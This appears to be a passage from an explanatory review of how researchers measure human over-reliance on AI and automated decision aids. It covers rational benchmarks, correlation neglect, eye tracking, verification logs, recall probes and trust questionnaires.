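All of these benchmarks assume that the user knows how reliable the aid is, which is often unrealistic. Suppose an aid, like the one Chen and colleagues used, is right on the first five cases and on only 73% of the rest, and participants learn after each case whether it was right. After five cases, a participant who began by thinking every level of reliability equally likely should put the chance that the next answer is right at (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. That participant should then follow the aid even when 80% sure of a different answer, although someone who knew the 73% figure would overrule it.

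The best reply is to calculate two benchmarks. One uses the aid's true reliability and measures how much accuracy people lost. The other uses only what participants had been told or could have learned by that point in the session, which makes it the fairer standard for calling anybody biased. This second benchmark requires an assumption about what participants expected at the start, since people who have used similar systems already have expectations. Researchers can avoid most of this difficulty by stating the aid's reliability and giving feedback, as Bartlett and McCarley did. Their participants therefore have little excuse for not knowing how reliable the aid was. The difficulty of the mathematics is also a weak excuse, because copying the aid takes no calculation.

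Users may also misjudge themselves. If the inspector is right on only 75% of the welds they feel 95% sure about, overruling an aid that is right 90% of the time is consistent with their beliefs but lowers accuracy. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes two experiments in which people gave an AI too little weight for different reasons. Among fact-checkers, the main cause was overconfidence, meaning they acted as if their own information was more accurate than it was. Among more than 225 radiologists, the cause was almost entirely "AI neglect", meaning they acted as if the AI was less accurate than it was. A benchmark based on choices alone would not distinguish these causes, although the fact-checkers needed to correct their view of their own accuracy and the radiologists their view of the AI's.

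Participants might also misunderstand the task. *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), a blog post on comparing people with rational standards, separates losses caused by misreading the information, updating beliefs wrongly and choosing the wrong action given those beliefs. It warns that a test of any of these also tests whether participants understood how the experiment would score them. Someone who thinks the aim is to show independence will overrule the aid too often without misjudging anything. Practice rounds and a few questions about the scoring rule before the session would catch many of these misunderstandings.

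### Shared errors and correlation neglect

The inspector's rule assumed independent errors, but people and AI systems often find the same cases hard. With two possible answers, this matters less than it might seem. If $b$ is the chance that both are right, then in a disagreement

$$P(\text{inspector right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{p-b}{(p-b)+(r-b)}$$

The person's chance of being right in a disagreement with the aid is above 50% whenever $p$ exceeds $r$, whatever the value of $b$. For the inspector who is 95% sure, $b$ is 0.855 if the errors are independent. If shared errors raise $b$ to 0.88, the inspector's chance rises from 68% to 78%, but overruling the aid is still the right choice.

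However, $r$ must be the aid's accuracy on the kind of case at hand. An aid that is right 90% of the time overall may be right on only 60% of the welds that puzzle the inspector. An inspector who is 65% sure should then overrule it, and a researcher who used the overall figure would mistake this good decision for under-reliance. Researchers can avoid this mistake by estimating the aid's accuracy separately for cases on which unaided people are confident and cases on which they are not. The framework of Guo and colleagues can account for errors that the person and the AI share, because it uses the joint record of the person's answers, the AI's answers and the truth.

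Shared errors matter more when people weigh degrees of evidence. Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence, and so counting that evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who adds key test results to an AI's recommendation without realising that it already takes them into account. Advice can never make a rational person's decisions worse on average, because they can always ignore it if it is useless. Amin and colleagues prove that people who neglect correlation can do worse with an informative AI than with none.

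*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tests a version of the theory on data. It describes a worker by two quantities, awareness and trust. Awareness is how far the worker allows for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Trust, $\hat\beta$, is the weight the worker puts on the AI's evidence divided by the weight Bayes' rule would give it under the worker's beliefs about the overlap. Of the two losses in Guo and colleagues' framework, Kong and colleagues attribute reliance loss to poor trust and discrimination loss to poor awareness.

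If $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has, a worker with zero awareness can do worse with the AI than alone only when

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\hat\beta}{2}$$

and the AI is weak enough. At full trust ($\hat\beta = 1$), more than half of the AI's evidence must be old news. Lower trust raises the threshold, so a worker who counts evidence twice may be better off trusting the AI less than Bayes' rule would recommend. Amine Bennouna, one of the researchers, compares the effect to an echo chamber in Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), because an AI that repeats people's thoughts makes them surer without giving them new evidence.

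The harm in this model is small. For example, a worker might be right 76% of the time alone and use an AI that is right 69% of the time, with 90% of the AI's evidence already known to the worker. If the worker fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap, their accuracy falls to 75.3%. In the worst case, a fully trusting worker loses about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. False confidence may be the more serious consequence, since a person who mistakes shared evidence for independent confirmation has less reason to look further.

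Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which paid online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Across the 2,199 pairs of answers analysed, accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% with the AI. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double-counting could do little harm. The data ruled out zero awareness but did not show how aware the workers were.

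The workers, however, clearly trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. They switched to GPT-4o's answer in 70% of the cases where it differed from their own. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, just short of the 88.4% GPT-4o reached alone.

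With Llama, though, the same rule scored 1.4 points lower than the real workers, probably because it used only two numbers, while the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning. Participants can outperform a benchmark that uses less information than they have, so a researcher who treats it as an upper limit could mistake good judgement for bias.

Radiologists may be more prone to correlation neglect. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. They concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign each case to a radiologist or the AI alone than to have a radiologist use the AI's help.

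### Unequal costs and base rates

In real decisions, the two possible errors are rarely equally bad. If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy patient, recall is the right choice whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that a patient is healthy, but an aid reports a tumour. If the aid is right 90% of the time for both healthy and sick patients, the odds of cancer are then (5/95) × 9, or 0.47 to 1, which is a probability of 32%. The doctor should recall the patient, even though the patient is probably healthy. If the two errors were equally bad, the doctor should overrule the aid.

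Researchers therefore have to state how much weight each kind of mistake carries before they can call such a recall an error of judgement. In an experiment they can set the weights through the scoring, as Bartlett and McCarley did by giving five points for a right answer and taking away five for a wrong one. Professionals bring their own weights to their decisions, so it is safer to calculate the benchmark for a range of plausible weights and count reliance as over-reliance only if it exceeds the benchmark for all of them.

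Base rates, meaning how common each answer is to begin with, cause a different problem. A well-known example used by von Felten and colleagues is mammograms, which detect 80% of breast cancers and correctly clear 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, an aid with these figures is right about 90% of the time overall, but only about 7% of its alarms (positive results) are right, compared with 99.8% of its all-clears. People who neglect the base rate will read the 90% as the chance that an alarm is right. A researcher who used 90% for $r$ in the inspector's rule would make the same mistake, because $r$ must be the chance that this particular piece of advice is right.

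If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, a 7% chance of cancer justifies a recall. A reader who has no other evidence and recalls every patient the aid flags is behaving rationally, although 93% of those recalls will be false alarms. If the two errors were equally harmful, the same behaviour would be extreme over-reliance.

Following an alarm because one has neglected the base rate may not be automation bias, since people make the same mistake with ordinary medical tests. A control group that receives the same result and stated accuracy from a human examiner would help to settle this. Giving the figures as counts, such as 8 true alarms for every 99 false ones, would also help, because a participant who still follows every alarm is less likely to have misunderstood the probabilities.

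The aid may distort users' estimates of the base rate. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, people neglected how rare dengue fever is. This neglect and the bias from training an AI on too many dengue cases reinforced each other, while an AI trained on balanced data could reduce the neglect. If a benchmark relies on users' own estimates of the base rate, researchers should therefore collect them before the first piece of advice or from the control group.

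## Recording what users look at and check

The decision benchmark takes the evidence a person has seen as given, so researchers cannot use it to fault a doctor who follows a wrong alert without opening the patient's record. For that, they need a record of what people look at and a standard for how much people should look at in each case. The standard is harder to set because most aids are partly meant to reduce how much users have to look at. If people look at less with an aid than without one, that may only mean they are using it as intended.

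### Eye tracking

An eye tracker films a person's eyes and calculates where on a screen they are looking. Software identifies fixations in the recording, the short pauses in which the eye takes in detail, and assigns each one to an area the researcher has marked, such as the aid's message or the raw evidence. Researchers calculate how long the person looked at each area in total (the dwell time), how soon they first looked at it, and how often they switched between areas.

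Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of a future system in which controllers share decisions with pilots. An aid warned them of aircraft on conflicting courses. When the aid worked, it improved their performance and reduced mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than without it. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it.

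These controllers looked at the radar more when they worked without the aid, so they were not just people who rarely looked at it. Looking less often with the aid is therefore a likely cause of the misses. The comparison does not show that they looked too little, since looking less often was presumably also how the aid reduced their workload when it was reliable.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied people using an AI that gave advice on chest X-rays. The 56 participants, from medical students to attending physicians, judged whether each of 24 X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there, without giving a diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, participants with the card switched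 their gaze between the advice and the X-ray more often, and looked at the X-ray for longer, than those without it.

Both groups saw the same X-rays with the same advice, so image difficulty cannot explain the difference between them. Some of the extra looking may have happened only because the card told people where to look. But the effect was clearest when the advice was wrong, which suggests that the card also helped people act on a mismatch. Comparisons between right and wrong advice are less reliable, because each X-ray always came with the same advice and the six with wrong advice may have been harder to read. Han and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but it would have been better to show each X-ray with right advice to some people and wrong advice to others. They also had no group without the AI, so they cannot tell whether the advice drew people's eyes away from the X-rays.

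*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study, compared how radiologists read chest X-rays with and without computer-aided detection. It found measurable changes in reading time, dwell time on lesions, time to first fixation, gaze path length and how much of the lungs their gaze covered. Coverage is probably the most useful of these for studying omission errors, because it can show whether readers still search the parts of the lung the computer left unmarked.

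Eye tracking misses what people notice in their peripheral vision. The areas of interest must also be far enough apart that a small error in the estimated gaze does not put a fixation in the wrong one. Some data are always lost, though the loss can be modest. Han and colleagues dropped 59 of their 1,343 usable trials because of poor recordings.

### Logs of opened evidence

A cheaper method is to hide the evidence until the user asks for it, and log each request. This works online with hundreds of people, and leaves no doubt about whether someone opened a document. But opening things takes effort, so people may check a gauge less often when they have to click to see it. The method may therefore overestimate how often pilots fail to check instruments that are in plain view in a cockpit.

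In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) logged which parts of a video people played. Their 917 participants answered questions about short or long videos in three rounds. Some had only the videos, some also had a helpful AI assistant, and some had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third. Each answer was in one segment of one video, and the researchers counted that segment as watched if the participant had played more than half of it.

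For long videos, participants without an AI were right 86% of the time if they had watched the segment and about 50% of the time if they had not. With the deceiving AI, these figures were about 81% and 20%. The share led astray, calculated as before, is 6% among those who watched and 60% among those who did not.

Participants chose for themselves whether to watch, so this result doesn't prove that checking protects people. Those who skipped the video may have been less careful in other ways, and people who skip a video when an AI is available may differ from those who skip it when they have no other help. With the deceiving AI, participants gave 60% of their answers on long videos without watching the segment. If the AI encouraged some of them to skip it, their errors are part of its effect, and a comparison among watchers alone leaves them out. As in the film experiments, the fair comparison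 is between the whole groups, and researchers can then use the log to help explain the difference.

To measure how much a check protects people, researchers would have to assign it at random, for instance by requiring some participants to play the segment before answering.

### Scoring checks against a full check

A log becomes more informative when the researcher knows which pieces of evidence a person needed. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin built a series of experiments around AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system in which students had to click on a reading to see it. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds. When a fault occurred, an alarm sounded and the aid named a cause. Every fault had its own pattern of symptoms, so the researchers could list in advance the readings that would confirm or refute each diagnosis. The score runs from 0 to 1:

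$$\text{verification score} = \frac{\text{listed readings opened before ordering a repair}}{\text{all listed readings}}$$

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports on 23 engineering students who dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it. Over the first nine faults, which the aid had diagnosed correctly, the students opened 60% of the relevant readings on average. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, and those who missed it 49%. The share of relevant readings students opened therefore predicted the error well before it happened, although only six students caught the wrong diagnosis.

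The aid also failed to raise an alarm for two faults. Bahner and colleagues measured how closely students watched the system between alarms by counting clicks in the two minutes before each fault. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training made 19 clicks a minute, compared with 14 among students who had only heard that failures might happen. At the first missed alarm, 18% of the students who had experienced misses in training failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 80% of the others. At the second, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the others had learned almost as much from one failure in the real session as the first group had from training.

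However, training with missed alarms did not make participants check diagnoses more carefully. In an earlier experiment by the same group, training with wrong diagnoses made students check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch the system more closely between alarms. People can evidently be complacent about one function of an aid and alert to another, so each function needs its own score.

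The rate of following a wrong diagnosis varied widely between experiments. Manzey and colleagues report that it was only 21% in the other 2008 experiment with this task, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. Most of the participants who followed the wrong diagnosis in that experiment also had not checked it fully, and students who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip checks.

In the first of their two 2012 experiments, Manzey and colleagues included a control group. Of 56 students, 42 used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one. Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 students in the control group (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault. The excess error is 36 percentage points, and the share led astray is 38%. More automated versions of the aid did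 not produce significantly more of these errors.

| Experiment | Students with the aid | Readings opened when the aid was right | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 60% of relevant ones | 74% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 93.5% of necessary ones | 43% | 61% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 92% or 97% of necessary ones | 12.5% | 45% |

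The two figures for the second experiment come from the students who worked a long session. Those who met a wrong diagnosis at the start opened 97% of the necessary readings from then on, and the others opened 92%. Across all 88 students, there were two errors at the end among the 44 who had met an early failure and nine among the other 44. Nearly all of that difference came from the short sessions, where the early failure had come only five diagnoses before and the counts were zero and six. In the long sessions, after 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were two and three. Students kept up their checking after an early failure, but the numbers are too small to show whether they stayed as hard to mislead.

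The change from "relevant" to "necessary" readings in the table matters a good deal, because relevant readings include some that are useful but not essential. In the first experiment of 2012, students opened fewer of the relevant readings as the session went on, while their score on the necessary ones held steady at about 93.5%. They seem to be growing complacent if scored on the relevant readings, but scoring them on the necessary ones suggests they are learning which checks they can safely skip, which is how Manzey and colleagues interpret it. Researchers who publish a verification score should also publish the list of readings used to calculate it.

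The students skipped checks mainly where checking took a lot of work. They made 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Students whose aid carried out the repair for them skipped these interventions most.

### When a check is worth making

Even a perfect list of necessary readings does not settle whether people should open them all. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out that a person with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even someone using an ideal monitoring strategy will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the automation fails. Missing a failure therefore does not prove complacency. They argued that researchers may infer complacency only if the person looked less often than the best possible strategy required.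 This objection applies directly to the 1993 flight experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which inferred complacency from missed malfunctions.

For a single piece of advice, the best strategy follows from a simple rule: check when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of checking. If $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $h$ the chance that a check would expose the error, $L$ the loss from acting on it and $c$ the cost of the check, the rule is

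$$q\,h\,L > c$$

A pharmacist might use an aid that gets one dose in 200 wrong, with a check that takes a dollar's worth of time and catches 90% of errors. Checking is worthwhile if a wrong dose does more than $222 worth of harm, which is true of most heart drugs but perhaps not of cough sweets. If checking sometimes leads people to reject good advice, the expected loss from those mistakes has to be subtracted from the benefit of checking.

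The rule applies to each reading separately. Once the first two readings agree with the diagnosis, $q$ is smaller and there is less for a third to reveal, so stopping early may be the right policy. As with decisions, a fair benchmark uses the value of $q$ that the person could have known. People's actual beliefs about the aid will affect how much they check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, those who trusted the AI more tended to use the underlying evidence less (correlation −0.29).

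In AutoCAMS, a repair takes 60 seconds, so ordering the wrong one wastes about a minute. With one wrong diagnosis in 19, a full check saves just over three seconds of repair time on average, and opening two to four readings takes longer than that. If only time mattered, the students who skipped checks were right. But a wrong repair on a real spacecraft could kill the crew, and Manzey and colleagues had explicitly told the students to check each diagnosis. The full check is a fair standard for whether they followed that instruction, but it is not an optimum in Moray and Inagaki's sense, because nobody specified how to weigh errors against time.

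The same gap makes it hard to judge the users of chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on the sources in fewer than 25% of cases on every platform tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Whether that is too low depends on the question. If 5% of answers are wrong and a wrong one loses the user five minutes, a perfect check saves 15 seconds on average, less than it takes to read most web pages. But a 12% click rate is alarming for questions about drug interactions, where a wrong answer can cause serious harm.

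Averages can also hide differences in how people check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) recorded how often participants consulted outside sources while using a chatbot for six questions. The two most common patterns were checking on all six questions (82 people) and on none (63 people). The study takes this as a sign that fact-checking is a personal choice. Habit could explain this pattern, but so could the rule, since someone who faces six similar questions should check all of them or none, depending on how much their time is worth. A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying the stakes from question to question and seeing whether people check more when the stakes are higher.

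Omission errors need a different calculation, because no advice arrives to prompt a check. In Skitka's flying task, a gauge that entered its red zone stayed there for ten seconds unless the student responded, so one look every ten seconds, or 400 looks over the eight flights, would catch every such event. Without the monitor, those looks would catch 78 gauge events, at about five looks each. With the monitor, only four gauge events went unannounced, so catching each of those would take 100 looks. Checking each of the monitor's 94 announcements would have been much more efficient, at about 16 checks for each wrong one. Students with the monitor therefore had good reason to look at the gauges less between announcements, but much less reason to follow announcements without checking them.

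If $\lambda$ is the rate of unannounced events, $W$ the time each stays visible and $M$ the loss from missing one, a look is worth making when

$$\lambda\,W\,M > c$$

This holds for every look, as long as the looks are at least $W$ apart. So if one look pays, the best policy is to look once every $W$ seconds, and if it doesn't, the best policy is never to look. Making the aid more reliable changes nothing until it becomes so reliable that looking stops paying altogether. The answer is different when harm grows steadily with delay, as with a slow leak. If each second of delay costs $k$, the best interval between looks is

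$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda k}}$$

and an aid that fails a quarter as often deserves half as many looks.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, built a fuller model of this kind for a flight simulation with one automated task, assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. They too found that the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. When they applied the model to existing data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which is consistent with complacency. But these participants became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient as their confidence in the automation grew. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

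That is a serious but not decisive challenge to the usual account. People generally get better at a task with practice, and they could improve at dividing their attention by enough to outweigh their increasing neglect of the automated part. Comparing how fast the different groups improved would help separate the two effects.

Tracking performance also gives indirect evidence of whether people put the saved attention to good use. If Skitka's students with the monitor had looked at the gauges less to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved. But they did not track significantly better than students without the monitor, and they found the experiment just as difficult. They missed more events and seem to have gained little beyond the monitor's help. This is stronger evidence of complacency than the missed events alone.

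### Looking without seeing

A person can meet any of these benchmarks and still learn nothing from the evidence. In the first experiment of 2012, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. The readings clearly contradicted the aid, and 13 of the 14 students without the aid correctly identified the same fault, so the evidence wasn't too hard to understand.

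Students who caught the aid's error spent much longer on each reading once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis. Students who missed the error spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues inferred that these students opened the readings without taking in what they saw. However, a student who noticed the contradiction and immediately dismissed it would have produced the same times. Total time would have been even less informative, because it combines the number of readings opened with the time spent on each.

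The questions in their second experiment were meant to distinguish these cases. Of the five students who had opened everything and still followed the aid, four could not report what they had seen. Of the 77 who had rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. Ordinary forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for the four who followed the aid, although a reading that contradicts the aid is also easier to remember once someone has noticed the contradiction.

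Moving information closer to where people look doesn't eliminate complacency. Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) superimposed the display for an automated task on the one participants were already watching, and still found the complacency effect. Participants were looking in the right place, so they must not have been paying attention to the automated task.

In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots received a false message reporting an engine fire during a simulated flight. Afterwards, 67% of them recalled other evidence that had confirmed the fire, although there had been none. A questionnaire asking whether they had verified the message would have made most of these pilots look careful.

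The aid may have shaped what the pilots perceived at the time, or they may have filled in the memory later to fit what they had done. The same doubt applies to the three students who misremembered the nitrogen flow in the life-support task, since the aid's diagnosis would have led them to expect a normal flow.

### Recall and detection probes

A recall probe, like the questions Manzey and colleagues asked, is the most direct way to find out what someone took in. It works best immediately after the decision, before memory has had much time to change to fit it. The questions should ask what the evidence showed ("What was the nitrogen flow?") rather than whether people checked it, because people have an obvious reason to say they did. Some probes should follow correct advice, where the expected reading matches the real one. If people do well on those and badly after wrong advice, they are probably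 reporting what the aid led them to expect.

The main weakness of a recall probe is that, after the first one, participants know they will be asked about the readings and read them more attentively. Manzey and colleagues avoided this by asking only at the end, which gave them only one observation per person. In longer tests, researchers can place the first probe at a different point for each participant and analyse later probes separately.

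A detection probe avoids relying on memory by adding a small event that calls for an immediate response. The researcher records whether and how fast the person responds. AutoCAMS included such a probe, an icon that appeared about twice a minute and that students had to click as quickly as possible. Response times did not differ significantly between students with and without the aid. But the icon had its own place on the screen, so it measured students' spare attention in general. A probe for looking without seeing has to be placed on the evidence itself, for instance as a small coloured mark that occasionally appears on a gauge. Someone who opens the gauge and fails to report the mark has looked without seeing.

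The control group should get the same probes, because people also miss things without an aid. Probes about the evidence may also draw attention to it and so reduce the errors under study. Leaving the probes out for a random part of the sample would show how large that effect is.

Gaze recordings might eventually make some of these interruptions unnecessary. In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) used air traffic controllers' eye movements to train software to recognise how they had dealt with a warning, including different kinds of failure to detect it. Their best model sorted cases into four types with 80% precision, so about one label in five was wrong. That is too unreliable for deciding why a particular controller missed a particular warning, but it may be good enough for comparing groups if researchers use probes on part of the sample to estimate how often the labels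 are wrong.

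## Recording what users believe about the aid and themselves

Two pilots can study the same gauges for equally long and still decide differently if only one of them believes the aid rarely fails. Eye trackers and click logs cannot record that belief, so researchers ask about it. Of the 22 experiments on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected self-reports alongside behavioural scores.

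Users' answers to questions about the aid and themselves predict their behaviour poorly. They are more useful for explaining behaviour afterwards, provided that some of the questions have right answers.

### The instruments

The oldest instrument still in common use is the Complacency Potential Rating Scale from 1993. Respondents rate how far they agree with 16 statements about everyday automation, such as that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. The scale is dated, and some statements concern video recorders and card catalogues. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave the 12 statements they could obtain to 475 online workers. The answers fitted neither the four groups that the scale's designers had proposed nor a single overall score.

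Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questionnaire statements, some about using automation to ease one's workload and others about monitoring it. Only the monitoring statements were significantly related to how often people said they would check automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. Both measures were self-reports, and predicting one questionnaire's answers from another's is much easier than predicting behaviour.

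Other scales measure trust in a particular system. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. The most widely used scale, the Trust in Automation Scale, has 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7. Researchers usually give it at the end of a task, because rating 12 statements during the task would be a long interruption.

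*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) introduced a three-item version of the trust scale for repeated use. The researchers first tested the full scale on 270 people, who read about an AI system that had performed well or badly. Trust was between 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations higher when the system had performed well. A model that included trust explained over 70% of the variation in people's intentions to follow the system, and trust was its only significant predictor. But the questions about intentions came straight after the trust scale, and someone who has just called a system dependable will naturally say they would follow its recommendation.

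Researchers can also ask users for numerical estimates, such as how often the aid is right or how likely their own answer is to be right.

| Instrument | What it asks | Usual or best time | Has a right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency Potential Rating Scale | Views on automation in general | Before the task | No |
| Trust in Automation Scale | Views on one system | End of a task or block | No |
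| Three-item trust scale | The same, more briefly | Repeatedly during the task | No |
| Estimate of the aid's accuracy | Share of its advice that is right | Before the first advice and after the last | Yes |
| Confidence | Chance that one's own answer is right | After each answer | Yes |

### Do attitudes predict behaviour?

The best-known evidence linking complacency scores to missed failures comes from *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh and colleagues, 1993). In a flight simulation, 24 people without pilot training had to catch malfunctions that an automated monitor missed. Among those who scored high on the complacency scale, people with higher scores tended to catch fewer failures (correlation −0.42).

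If half the sample counted as high scorers, that correlation is based on only 12 people. Its 95% confidence interval would then be about −0.80 to +0.20, which is consistent with a strong relationship or none. It is also odd that a general tendency would appear in only half the sample. Singh and colleagues called the relationship modest.

Later studies disagree about how closely trust in automation is related to behaviour. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and according to Merritt and colleagues, those who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. But Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the research in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it was, on average, "quite low".

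A US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), found no relationship between aviators' trust in automation and their use of it. Seventeen aviators answered questions about their general propensity to trust automation (trait trust). They then did four five-minute trials, each with four simultaneous tasks that they could hand over to automation, and completed the 12-item trust scale after each trial (state trust). Aviators with more trait trust also reported more state trust, but neither kind predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they chose to switch it on, or how often they accepted a prompt to do so. They accepted prompts more often when their workload was high.

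With 17 people, a simple correlation has to exceed 0.48 to reach statistical significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Even distrustful aviators also had reason to use the automation, since each extra 10% of use went with a task score about one point higher. The aviators used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had far more participants and a more relevant outcome. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, but they had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more of the errors and were less accurate overall, even after adjustment for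 age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. More sceptical participants rejected more of the correct figures.

Participants answered the attitude questions before starting the task, so their experience of it cannot have shaped their answers. Attitudes also seem to have mattered more than early experience. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all correct for the other half, but this made no significant difference to how they handled the rest. However, participants received no feedback, so many may not have noticed the early errors.

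The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so people who like AI may simply have been worse at reading the tables. The mix of cases also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. For example, if a sceptic misses 30% of wrong figures and rejects 25% of right ones, while an enthusiast misses 40% and rejects 20%, the sceptic is right 72% of the time on this mix and the enthusiast 69%. With one wrong figure in 20, the enthusiast is right 79% of the time and the sceptic 75%. The finding that enthusiasts miss more errors is therefore more likely to hold for an aid that is usually right than the finding that they are less accurate.

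Differences between the two studies could explain their seemingly conflicting results. The aviators had to switch the automation on, while the annotators saw a suggestion with every table. Patton (2023) draws this distinction in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* and lists trust among the influences on how much people depend on aids that are always present. The Army study also recorded use of the automation, right or wrong, while the annotation experiment recorded missed errors. Beck and colleagues might well have found nothing either with a sample as small as the Army's.

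Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a stronger link between trust and following wrong answers, but asked about trust at a less suitable time. Their participants solved seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, without knowing that it was set to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. The odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times higher for each extra standard deviation of trust in AI.

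The trust questions came after the puzzles. Someone who caught the chatbot making a mistake would reject its answer and report less trust, even if they had begun with as much trust as everyone else. Researchers who want to know whether trust causes reliance should measure trust before participants see any advice.

### A belief needs its own benchmark

High trust in a reliable aid is accurate, and low trust in it is a mistake. Calibration is the match between a belief and the truth, and the simplest score for it is believed accuracy minus actual accuracy:

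$$\text{calibration error} = \hat r - r$$

Here $r$ is the share of the aid's advice that is right and $\hat r$ is the user's estimate of that share. A positive score means the user overestimates the aid's accuracy. The students in Skitka's flying task estimated the monitor's accuracy at 82% on average when it was 94%, so their average score was −12 percentage points.

A trust scale cannot provide this score, because nobody knows what rating out of 7 would be right for an aid with 94% accuracy. Researchers can give different groups aids of different reliability and see whether the ratings change accordingly, as McGrath and colleagues did with their descriptions. This can show that people trust a more reliable aid more, but they might still trust both aids too much.

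Even a perfect estimate of the aid's accuracy does not settle how much to rely on it, because the user's own accuracy matters too, as in the weld example. If $p$ is the user's own accuracy and $\hat p$ their estimate of it, the error in their view of the aid's advantage is

$$(\hat r - \hat p) - (r - p) = (\hat r - r) - (\hat p - p)$$

A user might think that the aid is right 90% of the time when it is actually right 80% of the time, and that they themselves are right 85% of the time when they are actually right 70% of the time. They would see the aid's advantage as 5 percentage points instead of 10, so they may rely on it too little even though they trust it more than they should. This may be one reason trust alone predicts reliance so poorly.

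Group averages can hide errors that cancel out. If half the participants overestimate the aid by 20 points and the other half underestimate it by 20, the average error is zero, so researchers should also report the average absolute error.

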